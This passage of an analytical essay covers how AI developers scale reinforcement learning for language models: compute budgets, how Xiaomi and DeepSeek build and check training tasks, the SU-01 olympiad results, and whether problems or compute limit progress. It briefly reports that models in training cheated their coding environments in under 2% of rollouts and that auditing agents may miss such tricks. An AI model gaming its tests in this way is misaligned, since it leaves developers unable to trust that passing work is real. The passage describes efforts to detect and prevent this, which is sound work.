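| DeepSeek, R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours, 3.75% of pretraining | 32 per step for 10,400 steps |
| OpenAI, o3 | About ten times o1 | Not public |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably under 5% of pretraining | Not public |
| Alibaba, Qwen | About 5% of pretraining | Under 4,000 in one stage of Qwen3's training |
| Xiaomi, MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $2.6 million | 1,568 per step |

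Shares this small left plenty of room to grow. A tenfold increase from 3.75% would bring reinforcement learning to more than a third of the pretraining budget, and a second tenfold increase would bring it to nearly four times that budget. Some of the fast progress of 2025 may have come from such increases, but a developer can make only a few of them before reinforcement learning becomes the largest part of the training budget.

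Qwen's figure of under 4,000 problems may understate how many a leading developer needs. Patel and AJ point out that Alibaba was selective, requiring problems that the model had not seen in an earlier training stage, that covered many subfields, and that were as hard as possible while still within the model's ability. Alibaba then ran another stage of reinforcement learning in more than 20 areas. It did not say how many problems it used there, but Patel and AJ believe the number was much larger.

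### Xiaomi's $2.6 million run

Most of Xiaomi's tasks required the model to work as an agent, for example by exploring a codebase, changing it and running tests. Each training step used about 25,000 rollouts, which averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. On DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, the larger model's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during reinforcement learning. A smaller version's score rose from 48.7 to 65.7, and its reinforcement learning cost $0.9 million.

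*MiMo-V2.6* charts 30 training steps. If those steps make up the whole run, the model was given problems about 47,000 times, counting repeats, and produced 750,000 rollouts. Both numbers were about seven times as large for R1-Zero, which trained on much shorter problems. Longer tasks therefore let a developer use a large amount of compute on fewer problems.

The compute came to about $55 per visit. Buying 47,000 new tasks at $200 each, the bottom of the typical price range, would have cost $9.4 million, more than three times the cost of the compute. A developer with this budget has a strong reason to make its own tasks or use each one several times.

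Xiaomi licensed some tasks from vendors, took others from public collections, and built many itself. Language models turned code changes on GitHub into task descriptions, and agents found useful functions in existing programs and wrote specifications and tests for them. Employees contributed real requests from their work. The cybersecurity tasks drew on tens of thousands of confirmed bugs from OSS-Fuzz, a public bug-finding project. The model had to construct an input that triggered a particular bug, and a simple program compared the type and location of the crash with the original report.

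Xiaomi also automated much of the checking. A coding agent attempted each software task four times, and an auditing agent judged whether the tests had accepted the right solutions. Another agent searched the environments for ways to cheat, and Xiaomi repaired the environments until that agent could find no more. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of rollouts during training. The true rate could be higher, since the auditors were also models and could miss the same tricks.

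For tasks that were already easy for the model, Xiaomi multiplied the test result by scores for the quality of the solution and the way the model had worked. Two rollouts that pass the tests but score 0.72 and 0.30 for quality therefore receive different advantages. A task on which every rollout passes can still produce a training signal, but the model learns to write better solutions rather than to solve problems it could not solve before.

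### DeepSeek's account of its gains

DeepSeek has made the clearest statement by a developer that tasks matter most. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the company did not change its training algorithms after pretraining and put almost all of its effort into tasks and environments. It concludes that improvements in their scale, variety and checkability "account for essentially all of the observed gains".

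DeepSeek trained its model to write tasks, rewarding it for making them difficult and free of serious errors. The material came from public code and from sessions in which employees and partners had used its models. DeepSeek kept complex tasks and those the model had done badly. One agent planned each coding task and another built it. Several other agents then tried to solve it, and an inspector looked for errors and ways to cheat. A repair agent fixed those problems. Whenever DeepSeek reused a task in a new training run, it checked the new rollouts for signs that the task was faulty.

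If improving the tasks brought the largest gains, good tasks had presumably been scarce. But the effect of better tasks is hard to separate from that of DeepSeek's other changes. The model has 552 billion parameters in its main network, compared with 284 billion for its predecessor, V4-Flash, and its base version was already better before any reinforcement learning. The base model's score rose from 69.5% to 79.4% on HumanEval, a coding test, and from 68.3% to 74.1% on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek also increased the number of rollouts along with the number of tasks. Its claim is more convincing when it compares better tasks with new algorithms, which DeepSeek deliberately left out, than when it compares them with more compute.

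*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model matches leading closed models on standard agent tests but trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. This may be partly because good training tasks are harder to make in such fields, but a smaller model may also know less science.

### An olympiad gold from 25,000 problems

A modest set of problems can be enough to train a much smaller model to a high level when the starting model is already strong. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained SU-01, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. They started with P1-30B-A3B, a model already trained to solve physics and mathematics problems.

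First, they fine-tuned it on 338,000 solutions, checks and corrections written by a far larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning in two stages:

- **Answers:** For 96 steps, the model trained on 8,967 problems with checkable answers. Rules compared each answer with the reference, and a language model judged the cases that the rules could not match.
- **Proofs:** For the next 104 steps, the researchers added 16,287 problems without reliably checkable answers, many of which asked for proofs. Another model, DeepSeekMath-V2, read each complete mathematical solution and gave it 1 or 0.

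In the second stage, the model had to repair one of its own failed solutions in a fifth of the training prompts. When only one of eight rollouts solved a problem, the researchers also saved that solution and mixed it into later training, so that a rare success wouldn't be lost before the model had learned from it. They stopped using the saved solution once the model solved the problem in half of its attempts.

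The table shows percentage scores after each stage. AnswerBench checks final answers, while ProofBench grades whole proofs. In the last row, the model uses extra compute to check and revise its work.

| Stage | AnswerBench | ProofBench, basic | ProofBench, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
| Training on answers | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
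| Training on proofs | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |
| Extra compute when answering | – | 91.0 | 49.5 |

Training on fewer than 9,000 checkable problems raised the AnswerBench score by 17 points, although more than half of that gain only recovered points lost during fine-tuning. This training also improved proofs, even though the reward depended only on the final answer. The proof stage then added almost 13 points on the advanced problems and hardly changed the other two scores.

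SU-01 needed the extra compute to reach gold-medal scores. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it scored 21 points in a single attempt, enough for bronze, and 35 with repeated checking and revision, exactly the gold threshold. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, its score rose from 15 to 35, above the gold threshold of 25. Human experts graded the 35-point results, and an automatic system graded the single attempts. For each problem, the model could make up to ten separate runs of up to 30 rounds each, and it accepted only proofs that passed five checks in a row. On the USA problems, a typical first attempt alone used 106,000 tokens.

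SU-01 also passed the gold threshold at the 2024 and 2025 International Physics Olympiads without extra compute. The starting model had already passed the 2024 threshold, scoring 23.1 points to SU-01's 23.5.

This result is weak evidence that a frontier developer could manage with so few problems. SU-01 scored 57.6% on ProofBench in a single attempt and its teacher scored 56.0%, so the recipe brought a small model roughly up to its teacher's level. A frontier developer would not have such a teacher. The training also didn't test what happens when problems run out, because the answer stage used 128 problems per step and visited each one only about 1.4 times on average.

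The result does show that a huge collection isn't needed for this purpose. Li and colleagues compare SU-01 with NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade-2, a model of the same size that was fine-tuned on roughly 26.6 million examples and then went through a longer series of reinforcement learning stages. It scored 52.9% on ProofBench.

### What progress on longer tasks reveals

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

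A severe shortage of useful problems would be hard to reconcile with that pace. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the longest horizons are for tasks with checkable answers. Developers can make training problems for this kind of work more easily than for almost any other, so a shortage would be least visible here. The trend also cannot show how fast the models would have improved with more problems.

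A rising score looks the same whether the developer added problems, trained for longer or started from a better base model. Comparing OpenAI's models seems to separate these causes only partly. Kourabi and Patel report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, so 18 months of gains came from later training alone. But the base did not stay entirely fixed. They describe mid-training, a stage in which a developer continues to train the base model on text, including rollouts saved from earlier reinforcement learning. They expect OpenAI to use five to ten trillion tokens for this stage, compared with the trillion that Meta used for one recent model. Even if new pretraining contributed nothing, the gains could still come from either more problems or more compute.

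More compute alone would probably not have been enough for long. In the ScaleRL experiments, improvement on a fixed set of problems eventually levelled off. A developer that multiplied its compute by ten would therefore have good reason to add problems too, which makes the effects of compute and added problems even harder to tell apart.

Conversely, a run can stall for reasons unrelated to the supply of problems. Xiaomi trained the smaller MiMo model on coding tasks with and without a grader that compared the quality of successful solutions. Without the grader, the rollouts grew so long that more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate became hard to improve. With the grader, the gains continued through step 52.

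A clean test would be to train copies of one leading model with the same compute but different numbers of problems. Zeng and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a small model that had almost stopped improving, and found that new puzzles helped far more than the old problems did. No leading company has published a comparable experiment on its best model.

### Tasks, compute or generalisation?

SemiAnalysis puts the most weight on tasks. Kourabi and Patel argue that developers have to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch. They believe access to environments from American suppliers did much to improve two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* also suggests that a shortage of data could slow progress, even if AI models increasingly help to build their successors.

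DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's efforts fit this view, but they also show that models can now do much of the work of making tasks. That weakens the case for a lasting shortage of software tasks, but less so for subjects where checking an answer requires a physical experiment. Kourabi and Patel note that one biological experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours, while a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little. A model could propose many experiments and still learn slowly, because somebody has to carry them out.

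Compute may be the tighter limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token, whereas in Xiaomi's coding tasks a rollout of more than 100,000 tokens ended in a single pass or fail. This is one reason Xiaomi spent an eighth of the larger model's reinforcement learning compute on more detailed grading. If compute is the tighter limit, a developer with ten times as many problems would not have enough compute to use them all. But compute and problems can both be limiting, since a better-chosen problem yields more information for the same compute.

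Even a plentiful supply of problems might not produce general ability. In the podcast interview *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical obstacle could keep AI from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said models could become extremely good at everything people put into a test or an environment but still struggle outside them, but thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, of Thinking Machines, pointed to models' weak judgement and their inability to check their own work well enough. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten said much depends on how far the current recipe is from the best possible way to learn.

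Xiaomi's results give Millidge limited support. The company trained its model with four sets of tools and instructions for coding, then tested it with three others. With the unfamiliar sets, the model's average score on DeepSWE rose from about 50% to 66%. The model had learned something that did not depend on one particular setup, but the tasks were still all programming.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, a shortage of checkable problems may show up more as uneven ability than as slow overall progress. SU-01, for example, scored 61.5% on the olympiad-style questions in FrontierScience, a science benchmark, but 11.7% on the research-style ones. But the research questions are also harder, and much larger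 models did badly on them too.

Developers are already training models on work that no simple program can grade. About 13% of Xiaomi's tasks involved visual design, and on the open-ended design tasks, models compared the results and rewarded the better ones. SU-01's largest late gain came from using a model to judge whole proofs. METR finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. These results suggest that the gap can narrow, but proofs and web pages are still easier to judge than a research plan or a business decision, whose quality may not become clear for months.
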